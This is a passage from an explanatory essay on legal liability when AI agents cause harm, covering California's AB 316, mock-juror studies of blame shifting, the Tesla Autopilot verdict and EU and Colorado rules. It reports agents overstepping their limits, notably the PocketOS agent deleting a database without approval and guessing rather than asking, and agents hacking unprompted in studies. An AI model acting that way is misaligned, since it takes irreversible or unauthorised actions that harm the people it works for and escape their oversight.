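Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports the broader position that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. A company can be responsible for an agent that departs from its instructions, because the company chose to use the agent and decided what it could access.

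Ferguson's position is also narrower than the headlines suggest. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. Brinsa explains that Ferguson thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. So a company that directs an agent would normally be responsible for what the agent does, while the developer's liability would depend more on what it knew. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court decision supports the remarks. Ferguson wants to rely on existing law for now. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

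However, existing law may have gaps. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, who argued that US hacking laws fit agents badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer "intentionally", and a company whose agent breaks in unprompted may not have intended to. The agent's independence would then be more than an excuse, because a prosecutor could not prove intent. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that US law covers such agents. In October, *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reported similar doubts among speakers on a panel.

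### California's AB 316

California has legislated against using machine autonomy as an excuse. Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, and the section has been in force since 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*.

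Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so the parties don't have to argue about how independent a system was before the section applies. A coding agent that asks permission before every command meets the definition, but a script that sends stored greetings at random times probably doesn't, because it infers nothing.

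Subdivision (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers developers, deployers and users, but it doesn't obviously cover a company that only hosted the data an agent destroyed. The ban applies only to civil cases, so it would not help with Ohm's problem about criminal intent.

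The ban applies even if the statement is true. But it removes a defence without creating liability. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

Subdivision (c) preserves two groups of arguments. Paragraph (1) allows "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". It is odd to treat causation as a defence, because the plaintiff normally has to prove it, but the effect is fairly clear. Defendants can argue that the AI's action made no difference to the harm, or that no reasonable person could have foreseen it. Paragraph (2) allows other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so defendants can still blame each other or the plaintiff.

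The argument that nobody could have predicted what the AI would do comes closest to the banned argument that the AI did it on its own. Both may rest on the same log, which shows that no human gave the order. A plaintiff will find it hard to refute the claim that a machine acted independently, particularly if it did, but can use test results, customer complaints and earlier incidents to challenge the claim that nobody could have predicted the harm.

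### An invented lawsuit

Suppose a dental clinic in Sacramento asks a scheduling agent to fill the gaps in next week's diary. The agent postpones an urgent appointment for a patient, Ruiz, by three weeks to make room for two longer bookings. Ruiz's infection spreads, and she ends up in hospital. She sues the clinic and the agent's developer for negligence.

| Argument | Can the defendant make it? |
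|---|---|
| Clinic: "We never told the agent to move Ruiz. It did that by itself." | No, if offered as a defence, even though it is true: subdivision (b) |
| Clinic: "The infection had already spread, so she would have needed hospital anyway." | Yes, as evidence about causation: (c)(1) |
| Developer: "The agent never moved an urgent appointment in 40,000 test bookings." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability: (c)(1) |
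| Developer: "The clinic switched off the step that asks staff to confirm changes." | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault: (c)(2) |
| Clinic: "Most of the fault lies with the agent itself." | Probably not, unless a court counts software as an "entity" under (c)(2) |

The developer's 40,000 bookings would be strong evidence that the problem was unforeseeable. But if Ruiz's lawyer found an email from another clinic, sent two months earlier, complaining about the same thing, the dispute over foreseeability would be about who had read it. If the developer had only blamed the agent's independence, the email might never have seemed relevant.

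The clinic's first argument could still reach the jury indirectly. To show that it couldn't have foreseen the change, the clinic may want to present the log, which contains no instruction to move Ruiz. A judge could admit the log for that purpose and tell jurors not to treat the agent's independence as a defence. But jurors who have seen the log know that the agent chose to move Ruiz, and in experiments people blame the user less when they know the agent made the choice.

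If nobody had complained earlier, the confirmation step was on, and a receptionist had reasonably approved a change that was misleadingly described on the screen, the clinic might not have been negligent. Ruiz would then have to show that the developer designed the screen carelessly. If she couldn't, she might lose against both the clinic and the developer, even though neither was allowed to blame the machine.

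## How courts and juries divide fault when the machine cannot be liable

Ruiz sued the clinic and the developer because she could not sue the scheduling agent. An AI system is not a legal person, so unlike a person or a company, it can't own property, make contracts or be sued. If jurors think an agent was 15% to blame for an injury, they can't order it to pay 15% of the damages. Someone else has to bear that share, and the victim's compensation can depend heavily on who it is.

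### Routes to a person or company

Negligence, the basis of Ruiz's claim, is the most general route, and it concerns what the defendant did. An agent's autonomy can help the defendant, because the more steps an agent chooses for itself, the harder it is to predict any particular mistake. It can also hurt the defendant, because a careful company takes more precautions with an agent that can act without approval. At PocketOS, for example, a jury might think it careless to leave a key with full permissions where an agent could find it.

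Product liability depends on whether the product is defective. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in a case about a fatal crash, describes two tests that Florida courts use. Under the *consumer-expectations* test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the *risk-utility* test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product isn't reasonably safe without that design. Pointing out that the software chose the harmful step does little to help the maker under either test, because choosing steps is part of what the product does.

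Perceived autonomy matters in court because, under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary buyers expect. If buyers expect a car to brake for anything in front of it, a car that doesn't brake can be found defective. A company that exaggerates its product's autonomy may sell more units, but it also makes it easier to argue that the product is defective.

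Some product-liability rules are strict, meaning the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products.

Courts could also treat the agent like an employee. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it supervised them. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the 60% threshold that made it liable for the full damages. A court could likewise add an agent's share of the fault to that of the company that deployed it. The agent's autonomy would not excuse the company, since employees also decide how to do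 their work. The company might avoid liability if the agent abandoned its task altogether, as employers sometimes can when employees go off on business of their own.

The comparison with employees does not fully fit, because an employer is liable for a wrong the employee committed, and software can't legally commit one. It is also unclear who the employer would be, since Cursor supplied the PocketOS agent but PocketOS gave it its work. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks the law can deal with many mistakes made by agents, and that harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control".

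### Where the machine's share goes

Real verdicts don't show how much jurors blamed a machine, because verdict forms don't list it. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and first gave them the option of blaming the AI. Each participant read two of four stories about accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. In the data-loss story, an AI system deleted files on a server. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

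Participants learned three tests for legally relevant fault: whether a party had failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the party could have foreseen it. They then divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers did not treat the developer as a separate party, reasoning that two companies can settle their shares by contract. In the next phase, they told participants that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

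In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so in 40% of answers about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, but in only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. The researchers wrote the manuscript and data-loss stories so that the deployer contributed to the harm, and the other two so that it didn't. People may therefore blame an AI alongside its company more often than in place of the company. But the stories also differ in other ways. For example, deleting files looks more like an action by the AI than writing a diet does.

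Some participants mentioned the AI's independence. One, who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss, wrote that it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave the AI 35% but thought it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

Participants' blame of the AI was at most weakly related to how much mind they saw in the AI systems they use every day. At the end, they rated how far those systems can plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pleasure or pain (experience). The fault they had given the AI correlated at 0.12 with agency and 0.11 with experience, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. However, the ratings were not about the AI in the story. The agency questions were also fairly unreliable, and two-thirds of participants answered zero to both questions about feeling. Carro and Lagnado cite a study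 in which people who saw more mind in an AI did blame it more.

### Two measures of leakage

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measure it against two baselines.

*Absolute leakage* is the AI's original share of fault minus the rise in the deployer's share. It is based on the assumption that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault.

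*Proportional leakage* is based on the assumption that the other parties' shares, including the deployer's, should grow in proportion until they add up to 100. It equals the deployer's rescaled share minus the share the participant actually gave the deployer.

Three participants first gave the same answer for the manuscript story: victim 10%, deployer 40%, user 35% and AI 15%. Without the AI, these shares add up to 85%, so rescaling them to 100% gives the deployer 47% (40 ÷ 85), the victim 12% and the user 41%. The table gives the participants' second answers, with leakage in percentage points.

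| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 | −8 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 | 0 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 | 17 |

P167 gave the deployer everything. That is more than the deployer's rescaled share, so the proportional figure is negative. P099 rescaled the shares. P033 moved fault towards the victim and the user and reduced the deployer's share.

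Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The fault leaked only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage appeared in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This count excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, because they left nothing to rescale.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. The 73% includes people like P099, who only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. American courts often do the same when one defendant can't pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a court raised the remaining defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee will prefer the absolute measure, the 73%. The 27% is better evidence that people actively shift the machine's fault to the victim or user.

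Even that figure may overstate the effect of removing the AI. P033 moved 25 points to the victim and user although removing the AI freed only 15, so this participant must also have changed their mind about the deployer. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the apparent leakage may come from participants changing their minds. The percentages also measure how many answers had more than a trivial amount of leakage, not the average number of points that leaked. Among all 389 usable answers, including those that never blamed the AI, absolute leakage occurred in 18% and proportional leakage in 7%.

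### What leaked fault costs the victim

Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000. Under *comparative negligence*, the court reduces the damages by the author's share of the fault, so an author who is 10% at fault can recover $90,000. Under *contributory negligence*, which a few states such as Maryland and Virginia still use, an author with any share of the fault recovers nothing.

Other rules determine how much each defendant owes. Under *proportionate liability*, each pays only for its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full recoverable amount from any defendant at fault, and that defendant can then try to collect the others' shares from them. The difference matters when the user has no money, as individual users often don't.

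The table shows what the author would receive from each participant's second answer. The first three columns of amounts assume comparative negligence.

| Participant | Proportionate liability, both can pay | Proportionate liability, user can't pay | Joint and several liability, user can't pay | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| P099 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 | $0 |
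| P033 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

If both defendants can pay, the author gets $15,000 less under P033's division than under P167's. If the user can't pay, the difference grows to $25,000 under proportionate liability, because the author also can't collect for the fault shifted to the user. Joint and several liability brings the difference back to $15,000, because it protects a victim from fault shifted to a user who can't pay, but not from fault shifted to the victim.

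Under contributory negligence, the author recovers nothing in any row, because all three participants assigned the author some fault from the start. Leakage would matter more for a victim who starts with zero fault. Rescaling can't hurt this victim, since zero stays zero, but if a juror moves a single point of fault from the AI to the victim, the victim loses the whole $100,000.

Many states use a compromise in which victims recover nothing once their share of fault reaches 50% or 51%. Under this rule, even rescaling can leave the victim with nothing. Suppose damages are $100,000 and a juror assigns 45% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the deployer, 10% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer takes over the AI's share, the victim recovers $55,000. If the juror instead rescales the other three shares to total 100%, the victim's share becomes 45 ÷ 85, or 53%, and the victim recovers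 nothing.

In a final phase, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors adjust their findings once they know about such thresholds. Participants divided the fault a third time, with an on-screen calculator showing how much each party would pay. Some had learned a rule with a threshold, and others only rules without one. In the threshold groups, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Learning a threshold rule made people about 4 percentage points more likely to end up on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

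The participants who moved a share of fault across a legal threshold did not admit to doing it for the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". Under a rule that bars recovery at 50% fault, that change is worth $51,000 to the victim. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the level that made it liable for all the damages. This participant justified the change by assuming that the deployer had led the user to think the data would be safe, which the story neither stated nor implied.

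Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, though they acknowledge the burden on smaller companies. They also conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to help a victim get paid, but their experiment gives this only moderate support. Participants had already answered before they heard the rule, and may have wanted to be consistent. For contributory negligence, fewer than a quarter of the relevant answers assigned the victim 1% to 20% of the fault, the range where the researchers expected the rule to tempt people. They also cite a study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely than those in states with no bar to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault. That study can't prove that the bar caused the difference, but its jurors were deciding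 about real money.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided fault for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

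The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, but his share still reduced what Tesla owed. Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) puts the total compensatory damages at $129 million and Tesla's third at $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot where Tesla hadn't designed it to work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also criticized the name "Autopilot". McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much." *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (Axios, 2025) reports that jurors faulted Tesla for having too few guardrails to stop drivers misusing the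 system.

The driver thought that the car would warn him and brake if it saw something ahead. The victims argued that his overestimate of the car was partly Tesla's fault, because Tesla had encouraged the mistake and could have designed the car to guard against it. The verdict doesn't show how much the name influenced the jurors, since they also heard about missing safety features and about crash data that Tesla had failed to hand over.

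Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped. This is a serious argument about causation and may explain why McGee got two-thirds of the fault. He was also a poor example of a moral crumple zone, since he had his hands on the controls and had been warned to watch the road. But Tesla's argument answers the complaint about braking better than the other two. McGee might have driven differently if the system had refused to work on that road or had shut off when he looked away.

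It made a large difference that the victim was not the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. If McGee had been the one injured and had sued Tesla, the same split, with 67% of the fault assigned to him and 33% to Tesla, would have left him with nothing in most states.

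The driver's share of the fault could also reduce the punitive damages. Tesla says an agreement made before the trial limits these to three times the compensatory damages it owes, so it would owe $172 million in total. The victims say the limit is three times all the compensatory damages, including the driver's share, which would leave the $200 million intact. If Tesla is right, each percentage point of fault that a jury moves from the driver to the company adds about $1.3 million in compensatory damages and up to $3.9 million in punitive damages.

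Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, because a company can behave outrageously and still contribute less to a crash than a reckless driver. The better objection is that Tesla's own conduct wasn't bad enough to justify punitive damages. Tesla's motion cites a Florida standard of reckless disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter" and a 2025 decision in which a state appeal court rejected punitive damages on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

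Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in February the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where business groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

### The EU directive and the Colorado rule

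The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Colorado's new rule, *Senate Bill 26-189*, concerns discrimination. It covers "consequential decisions", such as hiring, that automated technology has "materially influenced".

| | EU directive | Colorado rule |
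|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Death, injury, damage to property, loss of private data | Unlawful discrimination under state law |
| What the victim must prove | A defect, the damage and a causal link, but not carelessness | Whatever state anti-discrimination law already requires |
| Division between companies | The victim can collect everything from any liable company | By relative fault, with no new joint and several liability |
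| Effect of the victim's own fault | Can reduce or remove compensation | No reduction unless existing law allows one |
| Start | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 |

The directive makes leakage to a user much less important, because a maker whose product's defect helped cause the damage owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's conduct also contributed. If the court found the car defective, a victim in the position of Benavides's family could therefore collect all of the compensatory damages from the carmaker, not just a third. Leakage to the victim would still reduce compensation.

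Autonomy doesn't give the manufacturer much of an excuse under the directive either. When judges decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This goes against Matthias's suggestion that nobody answers for a lift that learns by trial and error. Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The directive wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because it protects individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

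Colorado's rule keeps some of the fault from shifting away from the companies by limiting who can be assigned it. A jury that thinks a screening tool treated an applicant unfairly must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer, and can't assign any to the applicant under the new rule. The rule applies even if a human formally made the decision, as long as the technology materially influenced it. Like California's AB 316, it also stops companies from using the machine as an excuse.

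The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise arranged for. An employer who used a scheduling tool to reject job applicants would probably be solely liable. Where both companies are liable, the act voids any contract term that would make one pay for the other's part in the discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues' assumption that developers and deployers can settle their shares by contract therefore won't hold in these cases.

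The act replaces a broader Colorado law from 2024, which drew a federal lawsuit before the state began enforcing it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the replacement too.

### Making the machine a legal person

The law could avoid reassigning the machine's fault by making the machine itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" required to make good any damage they cause. Companies are already legal persons, though they have no mind or body. If the law required every AI agent to have insurance or a fund of its own, victims would know whom to sue and could be paid even when no human had been careless.

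The main objection to making the machine liable is that it has no money unless somebody provides it. In the manuscript example, jurors began by giving the AI 15% of the fault. If the AI were a legal person with no assets, the author could not collect its $15,000 share under proportionate liability and would receive $75,000 from the deployer and the user. If the AI could not be assigned fault, the author would receive $88,000 if jurors rescaled the remaining shares, or $90,000 if the deployer took over the AI's share. A company could exploit this difference by giving its riskiest work to an agent with a small fund, much as some businesses use a subsidiary with few assets.

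A large enough compulsory fund would solve this problem. But legislators could require the deployer to buy the same insurance, or make the deployer strictly liable, without making its software a legal person. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields opposed the Parliament's idea in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission did not take it up.

It is also hard to decide which part of an AI system would be the legal person. In the PocketOS case, a court would have to decide whether the person was Cursor's tool, the single session that deleted the database, or Anthropic's model, which thousands of other customers were also using. Each choice would put a different company's money at risk.

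The public may not want machines to have this status either. A third of the participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study were willing to blame an AI, but those in Lima and colleagues' study opposed letting machines own assets.

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws prevent judges from treating AI as a legal person unless the legislature changes the law. They don't change who pays for an accident today, because American law already doesn't treat AI systems as persons.

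## Whether policy should follow, correct or disregard these judgements

The states that ruled out AI personhood did so regardless of what jurors might think of a particular machine. On most other questions, lawmakers must still decide how much weight to give people's impressions. They can follow those impressions, so that the law assigns fault roughly as ordinary people would, or try to correct them by changing what people see and hear about a machine. They can also disregard them and give each company and person fixed duties in advance, so that nobody has to ask how autonomous the machine seemed.

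### Following common sense

Every harm has countless "but for" causes. Suppose a camper leaves embers burning, a stranger pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. This would not have happened without the camper, the stranger or the oxygen in the air, so a court has to select among them. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré argued that courts do this largely by common sense, on the same principles as people outside the law. As Carro and Lagnado explain, Hart and Honoré observed that people tend to pick free and deliberate human acts as causes over natural events, and later experiments confirmed this. Most people would say that the stranger caused the fire. If a gust of wind had revived the embers instead, they would probably say that the camper did.

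An AI agent is neither a stranger nor a gust of wind, but participants in the bank story treated it more like the stranger when it chose to hack. When the user had ordered the hack, they saw the user as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado contrast the ordered hack with a 2024 study by Cheung and colleagues, in which one human gave instructions and another carried them out. Participants in that study generally picked the second, presumably because a human could have refused.

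Jurors will use common sense whatever a statute says, so a rule that matches common sense is easier to apply. People may also stop supporting a law they find unfair. Many of Carro and Lagnado's participants would find it unfair if a statute made the user who asked for money pay as much as the user who ordered a crime. Their objection would be reasonable, because the two users did very different things.

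But the same participants put much of the blame on the AI, and a court that followed them would assign fault to something that can't pay. Hart and Honoré's observation doesn't justify doing so, because it concerns human acts, and people disagree about whether a machine's choice is enough like one. Carro and Lagnado call their approach "explanatory and descriptive" and don't recommend following their participants.

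A defender of common sense can reply that courts may follow people's views about the humans involved and still make someone pay the machine's share of the damages. Employers' liability for their staff already works roughly like this. Public support for a policy may not depend on whether it follows people's impressions of the machine. In experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an assistant as autonomous didn't detectably change support for bans, though it might change views about who should pay after an accident.

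### Correcting the impression

Some judgements change although the machine stays the same. Players thought a robot was less able to plan when it asked for advice it didn't need, and people blamed the user of the bank-hacking AI less when the story described it as a language model and a separate tool. The higher and lower levels of blame can't both be right, however much the user deserves.

Companies also choose many of the cues, and they can make an agent seem more lovable without changing its permissions. A caption in Chesterman's newspaper column presents Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as part of an industry-wide competition to make agents seem "less threatening and more lovable".

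Correcting these judgements requires knowing the right answer. Whether the agent or its user chose a step is a matter of fact, which people can often check in a log. How much the user is to blame is not that kind of fact, and an official who corrects the public about it may just be replacing one opinion with another. A change in wording can also give people relevant information, as when they hear a factory machine accurately described as "autonomous".

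Officials can avoid most of this difficulty by correcting what people believe about the machine and letting them decide who is to blame. A juror who learns that the agent chose the harmful step can still think the user was reckless to give it access. This approach works only if accurate information changes people's impressions, as it did for readers of the Corion stories but not always for people who had built their own companions.

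### Assigning duties by role

Fixed duties make impressions of an agent's autonomy matter less, because people know in advance what each of them has to do. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* makes the people who create, train, tune or orchestrate an agent answerable for its accuracy, quality, ethics and guardrails. It also has at least one person in each part of the business oversee how the company deploys agents. At an online shop, for instance, a marketing operations specialist might be accountable for tailoring agents to a campaign's goals. If an agent then sends every customer the wrong discount, the company can ask which of these people neglected a duty, and it doesn't much matter whether the agent "decided" to do it.

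California's AB 316 has a similar effect in court, since it stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

But a list of roles can leave someone out. A list of developers, deployers and users, for example, would omit Railway. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law on liability for agents still has essential gaps, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

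Duties must also suit the machine. An agent that can spend money without approval needs stricter checks than one that drafts emails, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act accordingly ties oversight to a system's level of autonomy. In McKinsey's scheme, someone assesses when an agent is ready to progress from "intern" to "supervisor". If that person relies on how capable the agent seems, duties will again depend on impressions.

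Neither problem is a good reason to return to relying on impressions. Legislators can fill a gap by adding a duty, such as a requirement that hosting companies delay irreversible deletions. A deployer can measure actual autonomy by listing what an agent can do without approval and testing what it does when a step fails. SmarterArticles describes a proposal from a group at Harvard to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent. Under this proposal too, control matters more than how independent the agent looks.

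Fixed duties can't completely remove the influence of impressions. A jury may still have to decide whether someone took reasonable care, and a juror who thinks the agent acted on its own may be more forgiving of that person.

### What a panel of 29 experts thought

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published an article by Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe on how an international panel of AI experts responded to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 16 of the 29 experts agreed and five strongly agreed. Five disagreed or strongly disagreed, and three were neutral.

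Most of the majority's reasons concern responsibility. Chesterman, who was on the panel, distinguished engineering autonomy from moral or legal autonomy, and warned that firms and governments can "launder responsibility" by talking as if agents decide things. AIhub draws the same distinction and calls confusing the two a "category mistake". Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil thought that treating agents as autonomous gives them an unearned legal and moral status. Mark Surman of Mozilla pointed out that people build agents, companies deploy them and someone profits from their decisions.

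These are good reasons not to hold an agent responsible in place of a person. They don't show that governance will fail if it treats agents as systems that choose their own steps. PocketOS might have done better if it had taken more seriously the possibility that an agent would act this way and looked for stray keys. The panel's statement could be about holding agents responsible or about treating them as systems that choose their own steps, so the 72% is hard to interpret.

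Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, replying that such governance doesn't necessarily fail. This is easy to defend if the governance treats an agent as autonomous when choosing precautions but still holds people responsible for what it does. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, who took a middle position, would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought that in other contexts "it may be just fine". An agent that files meeting notes can reasonably work without approval, because a mistake would do little harm. But low stakes don't make the agent responsible for the mistake, so Walsh's point works better as advice about supervision than about blame.

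Executives may picture agents differently from the panel. In a late-2025 survey reported in BCG's *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, 76% of respondents saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. A manager can think this and still accept responsibility for what the agent does. But people usually expect a coworker to speak up before doing something drastic, whereas the PocketOS agent guessed instead of asking.

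### How much weight the experiments can bear

Carro and Lagnado described each party's contribution explicitly so that participants would not be unsure what had happened. In a lawsuit, the parties often disagree about what happened. The participants were British and American users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and all had English as their first language. Unlike jurors, they heard no witnesses and didn't have to persuade anyone else, and nobody lost money because of their answers.

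What people say about a machine can also differ from what they do, and few of the experiments measured behaviour. Studies of professionals or real agents are fairly rare. Firefighters rated rescue robots in one study, and Anthropic reported usage figures from real agents in another, but neither study measured blame.

Results also vary between settings. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of self-driving vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than humans, and one healthcare study in which people judged humans and AI about equally. In a moral dilemma that Malle and colleagues studied in 2015, people blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice. In a farming story, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. A legislator who relied on the driving studies could easily write a bad rule for hospitals.

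The original researchers ran most of the repetitions of these experiments. Carro and Lagnado told two separate groups the story of the user who asked for money and got similar ratings from both. Nyilasy and colleagues found the same effect of an AI teammate in all four of their studies. But the extra blame for human drivers was much smaller in Awad and Levine's largest study than in their first two.

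Comparisons between countries are scarcer still. In 2021 Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that Americans and Japanese blamed robots in moral dilemmas in similar patterns. This is mildly reassuring, but the study compared robots with humans, so it doesn't show whether people in both countries respond the same way to a more autonomous robot.

Evidence of this quality can support cheap measures that are easy to reverse. Several teams have found that how a machine is described can change how people judge it, which is a reason to insist on accurate descriptions. The evidence can't support a rule that users bear half the fault when an agent chooses the means. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave such a user a blame score of 50 out of 100, but they rated each party separately, so that score isn't half of the total blame.

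### Comparing five measures

| Measure | Mistake it targets | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on product names | Buyers think a product needs less supervision than it does | Labels can change attitudes and blame, but there is little evidence about supervision | Experienced owners may already ignore the name |
| Interfaces that show what a system chose | Users confuse the system's choices with their own instructions | Plain statements changed ratings of an invented assistant | Users may not read them |
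| Records of who set the goal and the means | People guess who did what | Observers give a human more responsibility when they don't know who made the mistake | An incomplete record can make the agent look like the only culprit |
| Instructions to jurors | Jurors assign fault to a machine that can't pay | Mock jurors left the machine out when told to, but some moved its share to the victim or user | The instruction may not say who takes over the share |
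| A named human owner | Nobody answers for the agent | Mostly interviews and case histories | The owner may have no real control |

The case for keeping records is the strongest, because they are useful whether policymakers follow, correct or disregard these judgements. A good record of the PocketOS deletion would show what task a person had set, that the agent chose to delete a volume, and that nobody approved the command. It would also show who created the token and what it allowed. Without the details about the token, readers would learn only that the agent had chosen the means, and would probably blame PocketOS less.

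Many companies may not have such records. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a February survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs. Only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose also found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. If such an agent damaged a website, the owner might not know whom to sue. Arkose sells protection against these problems, so its figures need independent checking.

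An interface can help people judge a machine's autonomy before anything goes wrong. A coding agent could mark each step as "you asked for this" or "the agent chose this", and put the agent's irreversible choices at the top. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that designers could tune how autonomous and sentient a system seems. That is riskier, because a designer can tune the impression to increase sales. Requiring that the impression be accurate would be better than requiring that machines seem less autonomous, since people can also underestimate their autonomy.

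Jurors who are told only that an AI can't legally be at fault still have to assign its share of the blame to someone, so jury instructions also need to cover who takes on that share. If the legislature has decided that the deployer does, the judge can tell them so. Researchers could test the effect of such an instruction fairly cheaply by giving two groups of mock jurors the same case with different instructions.

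### When a named owner helps

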